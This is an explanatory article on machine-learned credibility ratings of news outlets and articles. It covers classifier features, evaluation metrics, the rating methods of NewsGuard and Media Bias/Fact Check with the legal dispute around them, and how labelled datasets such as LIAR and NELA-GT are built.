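# Machine-learned credibility ratings of news outlets and articles: features, labelled datasets and transfer to new settings

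## What a credibility classifier does

A credibility classifier is a program that estimates how far readers can rely on a news outlet or article. People first rate a collection of outlets or articles. A learning algorithm then searches the collection for measurable properties that go with high and low ratings, and the resulting program applies these patterns to unrated outlets or articles. It outputs a number or a category, such as low, medium or high credibility. An outlet, also called a source, is a news publisher, which researchers usually identify by its website.

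Search engines and recommender systems can use credibility ratings to favour more dependable material, and readers can consult them directly (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*). Researchers also use the ratings to measure the quality of sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for example, compares the websites cited in Google's AI-written summaries with those on the first page of ordinary search results. The sites cited in the summaries were somewhat more credible according to Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that grades outlets. A score computed from hyperlinks between news sites showed almost no difference, with the ordinary search results slightly ahead.

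Castillo, Mendoza and Poblete built an early complete system for social media. In *Information Credibility on Twitter* (2011), they trained a classifier to separate news topics that readers believed from those they doubted, and in *Predicting information credibility in time-sensitive social media* (2013), they tried a model trained on English topics on Spanish ones from a natural disaster. Research grew after the 2016 US presidential election, and part of it turned from posts to publishers. Baly, Karadzhov and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Factuality of Reporting and Bias of News Media Sources*, used ratings of 1,066 news websites. Methods also changed, from hand-made measurements of text to large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*,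 use a language model to examine each of an outlet's articles for accuracy, bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and combine the results into one rating. In *MEDIAREF* (2026), language models write a background check on the outlet instead of rating it.

### Credibility, truth and political bias

Researchers have not settled on one definition of credibility. Srba and colleagues found that it is explained using related words such as believability, trust and reliability. Castillo and colleagues used the dictionary definition, "offering reasonable grounds for being believed". This is close to what most systems are built to assess, which is how far an outlet or article deserves to be relied on, judged by stated criteria.

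A statement can be false even when there are good grounds to believe it, and true when there are not. A careful newspaper sometimes prints an error, and a website that invents most of its stories sometimes passes on a correct one. Eldifrawi and colleagues give the example of an honest expert who remains credible despite making a false statement when their memory fails on one occasion. Over many statements, however, credibility depends on accuracy, since a source that is often wrong gives poor grounds for belief. Credibility also applies where truth is hard to establish, as with speculation or a report that rests on a single anonymous source.

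Political bias is a separate property, since an outlet may favour one party in its choice of stories and still get its facts right. However, Baly and colleagues observe that far-left and far-right websites often score low on factual reporting. Judgements of bias can also depend on the facts. Eldifrawi and colleagues cite an article by PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, that called a claim by Donald Trump about unemployment "absolutely nonsense". Because the claim was false, they do not count the phrase as bias. If the claim had been true, the same words would have been loaded language.

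According to *AuthorityBench* (2026), research on checking claims mostly treats credibility as a proxy for factual accuracy, while research on rating outlets equates it with accuracy plus lack of bias. A classifier trained on ratings that penalise slant will give a partisan outlet a lower score even if its reporting is accurate, and that score will count as correct when measured against those ratings.

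### Claims, articles and outlets

Raters can examine three units: claims, articles and outlets. A claim is a single statement, which a fact-checker can verify or refute. An article usually contains many claims, and its rating sums up the whole article. An outlet's rating covers its record and habits across everything it publishes. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) lists framing, editorial bias, sourcing practices and funding among the things raters consider. The rating that a person or organisation gives a unit is its label.

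Fine-grained labels are more exact but cost far more to produce. They also tend to leave out opinion and speculation, which nobody can verify. Coarse labels are cheaper because there are far fewer outlets than articles, but they hide differences within the unit, such as one blatant lie in an article with a dozen correct statements. Many dataset builders save money by copying an outlet's label onto every article it publishes. These projected labels assume that an article from a reliable outlet is more likely to be accurate than one from an unreliable outlet, which allows for many exceptions. Verhoeven and colleagues note that unreliable outlets may mix in sound articles to look more trustworthy, and that reliable ones often run sensational pieces to draw readers.

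Inferring an outlet's credibility from its articles can also go wrong when few articles are available. MBFC rates Fox News as low in credibility. Eldifrawi and colleagues had only one Fox News article in their collection, a neutral and factual one, and their system rated the outlet high. In the batch of test outlets whose errors they examined, every misrated outlet had fewer than eight articles.

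The main reason to rate whole outlets, even though the unit is coarse, is speed. Baly and colleagues argue that fact-checkers work so slowly that a correction usually arrives too late to have any significant effect. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) adds that neither people nor machines can check every suspicious claim. An outlet's rating is ready before its next article appears. It is evidence about that article because a website that has published false stories before is likely to do so again, and journalists have long weighed information partly by its source. This reasoning doesn't cover a website founded last month, which has no past to judge, and machine-written text has made new websites easy to fill.

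### From labelled examples to a score

Building a classifier takes four steps: collect labelled examples, measure their features, train a model, and use the model to score new cases. A feature is any measured property of an article or outlet that the classifier takes as input.

Castillo and colleagues gathered bursts of tweets about 747 news topics and asked seven paid online workers to judge each topic from ten sample tweets and a one-sentence description. The workers could answer "almost certainly true", "likely to be false", "almost certainly false" or "I can't decide". A trial round had also offered "likely to be true", but the researchers removed that option because almost every topic received it. A topic got a label only if five of the seven workers agreed. The researchers labelled 306 topics as believed and 302 as doubted, and set aside the remaining 139 as ambiguous.

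The features included question marks, emotional words, links, the age of users' accounts and the shape of the chain of retweets. Training produced a decision tree, a series of branching tests starting with the share of tweets that contained a link. The tree agreed with the workers on 86% of topics, but the workers reported what they believed after reading a few tweets, so the classifier predicts belief rather than truth. The 86% also excludes ambiguous topics, which a working system would have to score.

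Logistic regression, another common model, makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Consider an invented classifier for articles with three features:

- x₁, the number of emotionally charged words per 100 words
- x₂, which is 1 if the outlet has a Wikipedia page and 0 if it has none
- x₃, the share of the article's checkable claims that outside evidence supports

The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the sum z into a score between 0 and 1:

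z = −1.0 − 0.4x₁ + 1.2x₂ + 2.0x₃

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For an article with five charged words per 100, from an outlet with a Wikipedia page, and with evidence supporting half of its claims, z = −1.0 − 2.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 = −0.8. The score is 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or about 0.31. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels the article "not credible". If evidence supported all of its claims, z would be 0.2 and the score would be 0.55, just above the cut-off.

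The algorithm learns the weights from labelled examples. Suppose raters had labelled this article credible (y = 1). For the score of 0.31, the algorithm computes a penalty of −ln(0.31), or 1.17. If they had labelled it not credible (y = 0), the penalty would have been only −ln(0.69), or 0.37. To reduce the penalty, the algorithm adds to each weight a small step size times (y − score) times the feature's value. With a step size of 0.01, the weight on charged words moves from −0.40 to about −0.37, because this credible article contains many of them. Thousands of such corrections, over all the labelled examples, produce weights that fit the collection as a whole.

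A score of 0.31 therefore estimates how likely the raters would have been to call such an article credible, not how likely the article is to be true. The procedure also does not distinguish features that bear on credibility from those that merely coincide with the label in this collection.

The three invented features represent three families. Style features measure how a text is written, for example its sentence length or emotional vocabulary. Outlet features describe the publisher, such as the age of its website or the sites that link to it. External validation compares what an article says with evidence found elsewhere. Srba and colleagues count patterns of spread on social networks as a further family, which Castillo's group used heavily. Some systems first turn features into credibility signals, which are intermediate judgements such as "the headline misrepresents the text", and then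 combine these into a rating, so that a reader can see what lowered it.

### Measuring success

Researchers test a classifier on labelled examples kept out of training and count how often its verdicts match the labels. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) gives a worked example with the counts below, and the classes are renamed here to suit news. Of 100 articles, raters found 91 credible and 9 not credible.

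| | Classifier: credible | Classifier: not credible |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters: credible** | 90 (TP) | 1 (FN) |
| **Raters: not credible** | 9 (FP) | 0 (TN) |

TP and TN stand for true positives and true negatives, the correct verdicts; FP and FN are the false ones. "Positive" here means credible. The usual measures are:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all verdicts that are correct
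- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of articles marked credible that really have that label
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of credible articles that the classifier finds
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- macro-F1 = the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes, with each class in turn as the positive one
- MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

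The last of these, the Matthews correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification.

This classifier has an accuracy of 0.90. For the credible class, its precision is 0.91, its recall 0.99 and its F1 score 0.95. But it caught none of the nine articles that were not credible, which are the ones a user would most want to catch. This failure is visible in macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes and is only 0.47 because the score for the "not credible" class is 0. It is also visible in MCC, which is −0.03, no better than guessing.

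Real studies show the same effect in milder form. A rule that gives every outlet the most common rating reached 50.84% accuracy on Baly and colleagues' three-level data, but a macro-F1 of only 22.47%. When Eldifrawi and colleagues predicted five levels of factual reporting from counts of accurate and inaccurate articles, accuracy was 0.90 but macro-F1 was 0.71, because predictions were worse for the rarer levels.

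MCC also helps when two studies have different mixtures of classes, because matching F1 scores can make a much weaker classifier look equal to a stronger one. The Twitter classifier of 2011 had an average F1 score of 0.86 on nearly equal classes, and its error rates imply an MCC of about 0.72. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a language model on news articles with projected labels from MBFC. Its F1 score was also 0.86 for articles from reliable outlets, but it was 0.57 for articles from unreliable outlets, and the MCC was 0.46.

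### Which examples go into the test

A score also depends on how researchers divide their examples into training and test sets. In a random split, they assign articles by chance, so the same outlets appear in both sets. In an outlet-disjoint split, no outlet appears in both.

The choice of split matters most with projected labels. Articles from one outlet all carry the same label, and they often share a byline format, an attribution line or a request for donations. A classifier can then score well on a random split by recognising the outlet. Such patterns are called shortcuts. They predict the label in one dataset but have no bearing on credibility, and they are useless for outlets absent from the training set. An outlet-disjoint split removes this advantage.

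Verhoeven and colleagues held back the outlets with the fewest articles for testing, until these made up about a fifth of the collection. They built further splits that hold back a topic, a political leaning or a type of unreliable outlet, and one that tests on other years. All these splits measure transfer, which means keeping accuracy on outlets, topics, periods or datasets that differ from the training data. When a classifier rates whole outlets and each outlet supplies a single example, even a random split keeps the test outlets out of training. But a random split is a weak test of transfer to a later year or to outlets of another political leaning, because chance spreads years and leanings evenly across the training and test sets.

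## How people rate news outlets

A classifier trained on outlet ratings learns to predict the raters' judgements, so the raters' rules determine what it can learn. Two organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), rate thousands of outlets under published rules. NewsGuard, a New York company founded in 2018, sells its ratings to advertisers, AI companies and readers. MBFC publishes its ratings on its website, and a 2026 citation study found references to MBFC in 372 scholarly papers.

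### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* (April 2026 version) lists nine pass-fail criteria worth 100 points in total. Five concern credibility and four concern transparency.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
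| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge, including conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names content creators, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives an outlet all the points for a criterion or none. It concedes that this makes the ratings somewhat less precise, but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. If a criterion does not apply, for instance because a site carries no advertising, the site receives the points.

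To rate a site, NewsGuard has a trained journalist examine it and draft an explanation, called a Nutrition Label. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, the journalist asks the publisher for comment. At least one senior editor and the company's two chief executives then review the result. A score of 100 means "high credibility", 75–99 "generally credible" and 60–74 "credible with exceptions". NewsGuard describes sites below 60 as unreliable, and reserves its strongest warning for those below 40. Satire sites and platforms for users' own posts get a description but no score.

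The total mixes accuracy with openness, so a ten-point gap between two outlets does not show that the higher-scoring one is more accurate. One outlet might publish no serious falsehoods but fail all four transparency criteria, never issue corrections and blend news with opinion. It would score 50 and be rated "unreliable". An outlet that publishes serious falsehoods loses 22 points, and probably another 18, because that failure is itself a ground for failing the criterion on responsible reporting. If it passes everything else, it scores 60 and is rated "credible with exceptions". Many such outlets would also leave their falsehoods uncorrected, which would lower their score to 47.5.

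NewsGuard acknowledges another distortion. Professional outlets in dangerous places may withhold reporters' names to protect them, and so score 95 instead of 100.

### The three scales of Media Bias/Fact Check

Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, last updated in August 2026, describes separate ratings for factual reporting, political bias and credibility. Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and more when an outlet is large or inconsistent. The primary editor makes the final decision.

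The factual reporting score runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst). It is a weighted average of four components, each on the same scale:

score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

MBFC rates an outlet's factual reporting as "very high" for a score of 0, "high" for scores up to 1.9, "mostly factual" up to 4.4, "mixed" up to 6.4, "low" up to 8.4 and "very low" above that. In MBFC's example, an outlet with component scores of 4, 6, 7 and 6 gets 5.45, which is "mixed".

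The fact-check component adds one point for each failed fact check in the past five years that the outlet has not corrected, up to ten. MBFC takes most of these from members of the International Fact-Checking Network, an association of fact-checking organisations, and adds cases that its own reviewers document. The component does not adjust for how much an outlet publishes, so one with hundreds of stories a day has more chances to accumulate points than a weekly. An obscure outlet may have a clean record because nobody has checked it.

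The bias scale runs from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). An outlet's score depends mostly on its economic and social positions, which count for 35% each. The balance of its straight news reporting and the slant of its editorials count for 15% each. MBFC says the scale is still tailored mainly to the United States.

The credibility rating combines these results with other information. An outlet gets up to 4 points for factual reporting, up to 3 for lack of bias, up to 2 for traffic and 1 for having existed for ten years. It loses up to 2 points if its country restricts the press. Six points or more mean high credibility, 3–5 medium and 0–2 low, although some categories, such as conspiracy sites, are automatically low. MBFC gives three examples:

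| Points for | Reuters | Bangkok Post | The Daily Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual reporting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lack of bias | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Traffic | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Age | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Press freedom | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| **Credibility** | high | medium | low |

The Bangkok Post and The Daily Defender are both rated "mixed" for factual reporting, but the Post's credibility rating is a level higher because it is older, less partisan and more widely read. If it were in a country with a free press, it would score 6 points and be rated "high". A classifier that uses web traffic as a feature will predict the credibility label partly because traffic was used to calculate that label. The factual reporting scale avoids this problem, though one-sidedness still counts for a tenth of it. *A New Classifier for News Content Quality* (Snurb, 2026) reports that, at a conference in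 June 2026, Magdalena Wojcieszak criticised existing measures for conflating quality with ideological bias.

### Shorter lists and ratings by lay people

Ad Fontes Media, a US company, starts from individual articles and shows, each scored by analysts from the left, centre and right for reliability (0 to 64) and bias (−42 to +42). Its *FactCheck.org Bias and Reliability* gives that fact-checking site 46.28 for reliability and −1.77 for bias. Reliability scores above 36 are generally good. Its *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) defines the bias categories by the positions of current US elected officials, so the same article could get a different bias score in another decade.

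Other lists serve narrower purposes. PolitiFact's 2017 list of fake news sites names websites where its staff had found fabricated stories. It contains no reliable outlets, so researchers who train models on it must find examples of reliable outlets elsewhere. Wikipedia's list of perennial sources summarises editors' repeated arguments about which outlets its articles may cite. Its categories range from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", and an outlet can have separate entries for different subject areas. The list omits outlets that editors have seldom argued about, regardless of their quality.

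Ordinary readers can also rate outlets, at much lower cost. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) ran two surveys that asked nearly 2,000 Americans in total how well they knew 60 outlets and how much they trusted them. The outlets included mainstream media, hyperpartisan websites and websites that publish blatantly false stories. Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less than Democrats did, but both groups trusted them far more than the other outlets. With the two parties weighted equally, the average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

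That figure partly reflects the choice of outlets, since national newspapers are easy to rank above hoax sites. When the researchers excluded people who did not know an outlet, the remaining ratings were much worse at separating good outlets from bad ones. Distrusting unfamiliar outlets helps people reject hoax sites, but it also leads them to underrate careful outlets that few people have heard of.

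### How well the ratings agree

With so many scales available, a study's results could depend on whose ratings the researchers chose. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that the sets generally correlated highly with one another. They then built a combined score for 11,520 websites.

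No rater covers all of these websites, so the team first used imputation, which estimates an outlet's missing ratings from the ratings it does have. They then applied principal component analysis, which reduces several related measurements to a few summary scores. In its usual form, the method puts every set of ratings on a common scale, z, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then computes a weighted sum for each outlet:

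combined score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

The method chooses the weights that spread the outlets' scores as widely as possible, with the squared weights summing to 1. Raters who agree with the others receive large weights. If two raters correlate at 0.9 with each other but only at 0.3 with a third, they each receive a weight of 0.66 and the third receives 0.37, even if the third is the only accurate rater.

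High correlations between ratings are good evidence that they do not just reflect the whims of individual analysts, and suggest that the raters apply a common standard. That standard could still be wrong, because raters with similar training and sources can make the same mistakes. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (2022) compares two rating organisations and describes the criteria of both as inspired by principles of good journalism. If those principles favour established newsrooms over equally accurate newcomers, the two organisations' ratings will share that bias and still agree.

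Some lists also copy others. Hearing Voices' *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources* takes its entries from MBFC, so agreement between the two adds no evidence. A better test of the shared standard would be to check the claims in randomly drawn articles, with the outlets' names removed, and compare the error rates with the ratings.

### Missing outlets, changing ratings and cut-offs

NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 online sources, which by its own figures account for over 95% of engagement. The sources it leaves out include many small, local and new outlets. A classifier would be most useful for these outlets, but they are also the least like its training examples. Coverage is also thinner outside English. To widen coverage, Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combine many lists, some of them tiny, on a scale from 0 to 1. For European outlets, they draw on 365 websites used by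 Courrier International, a French weekly that translates foreign articles. An analyst at Science Feedback converted the weekly's written descriptions of these sources into numbers.

Ratings go out of date as outlets change. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 websites have improved their practices after contact with its analysts. It can deduct 12.5 points from an outlet that publishes no corrections for 12 months, and MBFC disregards failed fact checks after five years. Raters also change their rules. MBFC has applied its present method only to outlets reviewed since January 2025, so a download of its ratings may mix old and new standards. In October 2022, the Iffy Index switched from MBFC's factual reporting scale to its credibility rating, which rewards lack of bias. The strength of a site's political leaning can therefore affect whether it qualifies for the index, although the direction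 does not, and the index's makers say that leaning is not a factor.

Changes in which sites a rater covers can also distort comparisons over time. The Center for Social Media Responsibility's *Iffy Quotient* tracks unreliable websites on social media platforms from 2016 onwards. It uses NewsGuard's ratings, or those of Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) for sites NewsGuard hasn't rated. NewsGuard covered more of the sites that were popular in 2019 than of those popular in 2016, so part of any trend could come from the shift from MBFC's ratings to NewsGuard's.

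Many researchers convert a rating scale into two classes, often by splitting NewsGuard's scores at 60. NewsGuard used to show a red mark below that score and a green one above it, but now displays the number, as its *Making Our Scoring System Clearer* explains. Splitting the scores this way can give perverse results near the cutoff. An outlet that fails only the two most heavily weighted criteria, on false content and responsible reporting, scores 60 and is classed as reliable. An outlet that publishes no serious falsehoods but fails on responsible reporting, corrections and headlines is classed as unreliable, with a score of 59.5.

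With a cutoff at 60, a classifier no longer has to tell a score of 5 from one of 55, but it must separate 59.5 from 60. Dropping the middle of the scale instead makes the task easier and raises the reported accuracy. Castillo and colleagues did something similar when they set aside ambiguous topics. Even raters whose scores correlate perfectly can disagree about which outlets pass the cutoff. If one rater scored every outlet exactly 20 points lower than another, they would classify many outlets differently.

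### The dispute over who may rate the press

US conservatives have long accused NewsGuard of political bias. *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023) reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026) objected that Chinese state media outscore many American outlets and that NewsGuard licenses these ratings to AI companies. Such a ranking is possible under NewsGuard's weights because an outlet can fail the two heaviest criteria and still get 60 points for its headlines, corrections and disclosures.

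The critics' best argument is that the ratings depend on the judgement of NewsGuard's staff, who decide which falsehoods are significant and which topics are important. If they notice one political side's errors sooner, they will fail more of its outlets, even under neutral rules. Such ratings can have large consequences, because advertising agencies have used them to decide where to spend their clients' money.

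NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical, since there is no liberal or conservative way to publish a correction. It also publishes the reasons for its ratings and any response from the outlet. In a petition to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, NewsGuard (2026) added that many major left-leaning outlets score lower than comparable right-leaning ones, giving the example of MSNBC, which scored lower than Fox News. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) faces a similar complaint because it rates more right-leaning sources than left-leaning ones as low in credibility. MBFC's *About This Data* attributes this to partisan disinformation networks, anti-science positions and the sources that people submit for review.

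A 25-point gap could come from biased raters or from a real difference between the outlets, and only an independent measure of accuracy could separate the two. NewsGuard's counterexamples are evidence against FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's charge that it "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets, but they cannot refute a difference in average ratings. The survey by Pennycook and Rand offers the raters some support, since Republicans also trusted mainstream outlets more than hyperpartisan ones. However, it measured trust, not accuracy, and it provides little evidence about outlets in the middle of the scale, which are the subject of much of the dispute.

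The dispute reached the US government in May 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018. Ferguson, in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, described the demand as part of a wider investigation into whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to boycott publishers, using lists such as NewsGuard's. The FTC had sent similar demands to other organisations. NewsGuard had by then handed over 41,183 pages. It called the demand retaliation for its journalism and sued in February 2026.

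The FTC had meanwhile attached a condition to the merger of two advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, that effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard. In April 2026 the FTC reached a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The three companies may not direct advertising according to views on the accuracy of news reporting unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC then dropped its demand for records, saying it no longer needed them. NewsGuard argued that the settlement made the harm worse by cutting it off from more customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm.

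NewsGuard appealed, and at a hearing on October 6, 2026, its lawyers asked a federal appeals court in Washington to block the Omnicom condition, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). The judges asked what harm the company had suffered, Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported. News outlets had reported no decision by early December. A ruling would not establish whether the ratings are fair, because the case concerns the limits of government power. NewsGuard itself argues that the First Amendment would protect even biased ratings.

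## How labelled article datasets are built

A list such as Media Bias/Fact Check's (MBFC) contains outlet ratings but no articles. To train a classifier on article text, researchers must collect the articles and label them by claim, by article or by outlet. Most of the largest collections give each article its outlet's rating, which takes almost no work per article.

### Claims: LIAR

Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact's editors had given one of six ratings, from "true" down to "pants on fire". The statements come from debates, interviews, advertisements, tweets and Facebook posts, and most date from 2007 to 2016. Donald Trump's remark that US gross domestic product is never below zero got the lowest rating because growth had been negative 42 times in 68 years.

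A PolitiFact reporter had researched each statement and published the reasons for the rating. Wang reread a sample of these reports to see whether the ratings seemed right, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is high, but it comes from a check made after reading PolitiFact's own argument, so it is weaker evidence than a second, independent rating would be.

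The statements average only 18 words, which makes them harder to use than the labels suggest. Wang's best text-only model picked the correct rating for 27.0% of test statements, while always choosing the most common rating scored 20.8%. The text often does not contain enough information to judge. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) asked eight experts whether claims from 29 datasets could be checked as written. Their example of an uncheckable claim is "The senator said the earth is flat", which does not name the senator. Without a web search, at least half of the claims were uncheckable. In LIAR and most of the other datasets, more than a quarter remained uncheckable even with a search.

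For each speaker, the LIAR dataset lists how many statements received each rating, and these counts include the statement to be classified. Unless researchers subtract that statement's rating before using the counts as features, they give the classifier information about the label it is supposed to predict.

### Articles: the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus

Whole articles supply more context but take longer to check. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) built on work by five BuzzFeed journalists, who had checked, claim by claim, everything that nine outlets posted on Facebook on seven weekdays in September 2016. Three of the outlets were mainstream (ABC News, CNN and Politico), three were hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) and left-wing, and three were hyperpartisan and right-wing.

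A plain choice between true and false proved unworkable, since hardly any fake story is false throughout. The journalists therefore used four ratings: mostly true, a mixture of true and false, mostly false, and no factual content. They took posts from all nine outlets in rotation, to avoid bias towards particular publishers. When in doubt they asked a colleague for a second opinion, and someone else rechecked every "mostly false" verdict. The 1,627 articles that Potthast and colleagues recovered have these ratings:

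| Outlets | Mostly true | Mixture | Mostly false | No factual content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 806 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 826 |
| Hyperpartisan, left-wing | 182 | 51 | 15 | 8 | 256 |
| Hyperpartisan, right-wing | 276 | 153 | 72 | 44 | 545 |

Hyperpartisan outlets published 97% of the articles rated mostly false or a mixture of true and false. But 57% of the articles from these outlets were rated mostly true, including 28 of the 30 from one outlet, The Other 98%.

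Labelling articles this carefully keeps a dataset small, and the corpus covers nine outlets during one election campaign. A more recent collection, MultiDis, has nearly 2,000 articles from 44 outlets. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that its raters first received three days of training. Two people then rated each article independently, and a supervisor reviewed both ratings. Experts had sorted the outlets into reliable, mixed and unreliable, but the organisers hid these categories from the raters so that an outlet's reputation would not sway them. The raters agreed fully on 86.78% of articles.

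*MisSpans* (2026) has still finer labels. Two language specialists marked the false passages within fake stories and explained what was wrong with each. They practised on 30 pairs of real and fake stories until their agreement stabilised, then divided the remaining 250 stories between them.

### Outlets: the NELA-GT series

Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) argued in *NELA-GT-2018* that expert fact-checking could never supply enough data, because machine learning needs thousands of examples and the news would be out of date by the time experts had checked that many. Fact-checkers also favour stories that are popular on social media, which is a poor guide to what people read. For example, the Drudge Report was then the 41st most visited website in the United States, but only 4% of its visits came through social media links.

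The researchers collected 713,534 articles from 194 outlets using a program that read the outlets' RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new articles, twice a day from February to November 2018. They began with mainstream outlets and with sites known from earlier studies or from well-publicised false stories. They then searched Google for the collected headlines and added other outlets that appeared in the results. They left out small local outlets and any site without a working feed. For labels, they combined the ratings of eight organisations, including NewsGuard and MBFC, but 40 outlets had no rating from any of them.

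Later editions grew larger and came to depend on a single rater. *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2020) has 1.12 million articles from 260 outlets. It dropped NewsGuard's ratings because the company had put them behind a paywall, and it introduced a rule for converting MBFC's ratings into three classes. An outlet is "unreliable" if MBFC lists it as a conspiracy or pseudoscience site or rates its factual reporting low or very low. It is "mixed" if the factual rating is mixed, and "reliable" if the rating is high or very high. *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) has nearly 1.8 million articles from 519 outlets. *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) has 1,778,361 articles from 361 outlets, and by then MBFC was the only source of labels.

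### From NELA-GT to misinfo-general

Raw collections of this size contain a great deal of debris. Verhoeven and colleagues merged six NELA collections, covering 2017 to 2022 and containing 7.2 million articles, into a cleaner dataset called misinfo-general. They worked in six steps:

1. **Relabelling (6.7 million articles left).** They used web addresses to trace articles to their original publishers. They removed social media sites and aggregators, which mostly pass on other outlets' work. They then looked up each outlet's MBFC entry as of October 2024. Outlets listed as questionable, as conspiracy or pseudoscience sites, or as satire became "unreliable", and all others "reliable".
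2. **Exact duplicates (5.6 million left).** Many repeated texts were not articles at all, but error messages, podcast descriptions, advertising banners and even the Lord's Prayer. Texts found on only one site would have served as shortcuts.
3. **Malformed text (4.7 million left).** They discarded texts that had no title, that were less than three times as long as their title, or that consisted largely of symbols.
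4. **Near duplicates (4.3 million left).** They removed any article in which more than 5% of the sentences were duplicates from the same outlet.
5. **Other languages (4.2 million left).** A language detector picked out the remaining texts that were not in English.
6. **Masking.** They replaced web addresses, Twitter names and each outlet's mentions of itself with neutral placeholders.

The finished dataset has 4.2 million articles from 488 outlets, after cleaning removed 43% of the original material. The researchers left in bylines and donation requests because further cleaning would have made the text less realistic. They trained a model to identify each article's outlet, to test how much the remaining text revealed about where it was published. Its MCC was 0.18, compared with 0.46 for a model predicting reliability, and it recognised few outlets besides the largest. Recognising individual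 outlets therefore cannot account for all of the reliability model's success, but it could account for some, because the most prolific tenth of outlets published 40–60% of each year's articles.

Even after cleaning, the labels depend on how each dataset groups outlet ratings and on when the outlets were rated. Outlets with a "mixed" factual rating form a separate class under the NELA-GT-2019 rule but can count as reliable in misinfo-general. A rating from 2024 may not fit an article from 2017. At least two sites, Viral News Network and Infinite Unknown, changed owners while the NELA team was collecting their articles.

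### How noisy projected labels are

On September 6, 2018, the Daily Mail reported that Roy Moore, a failed Senate candidate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021), Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues judged the story reliable and very similar to coverage that day from highly rated outlets such as the BBC. But MBFC rated the Daily Mail's factual reporting "low", so the article is labelled "unreliable" and classifiers are trained on an ordinary news report as an example of unreliable news.

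Verhoeven and colleagues read 157 articles from misinfo-general, spread across kinds of outlet and political leanings, to judge whether each article, taken in isolation, broke common journalistic norms. Thirty articles (19%) probably or almost certainly did, and 26 of these came from unreliable outlets. The other four came from reliable outlets whose factual reporting MBFC rated "mixed" or lower.

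The labels are thus somewhat informative, but many articles from unreliable outlets must have passed the check. If as few as a third of the sample (52 articles) came from such outlets, half of those looked acceptable. Some of them may still have been false, because a reader who sees an article in isolation will miss a well-written fabrication.

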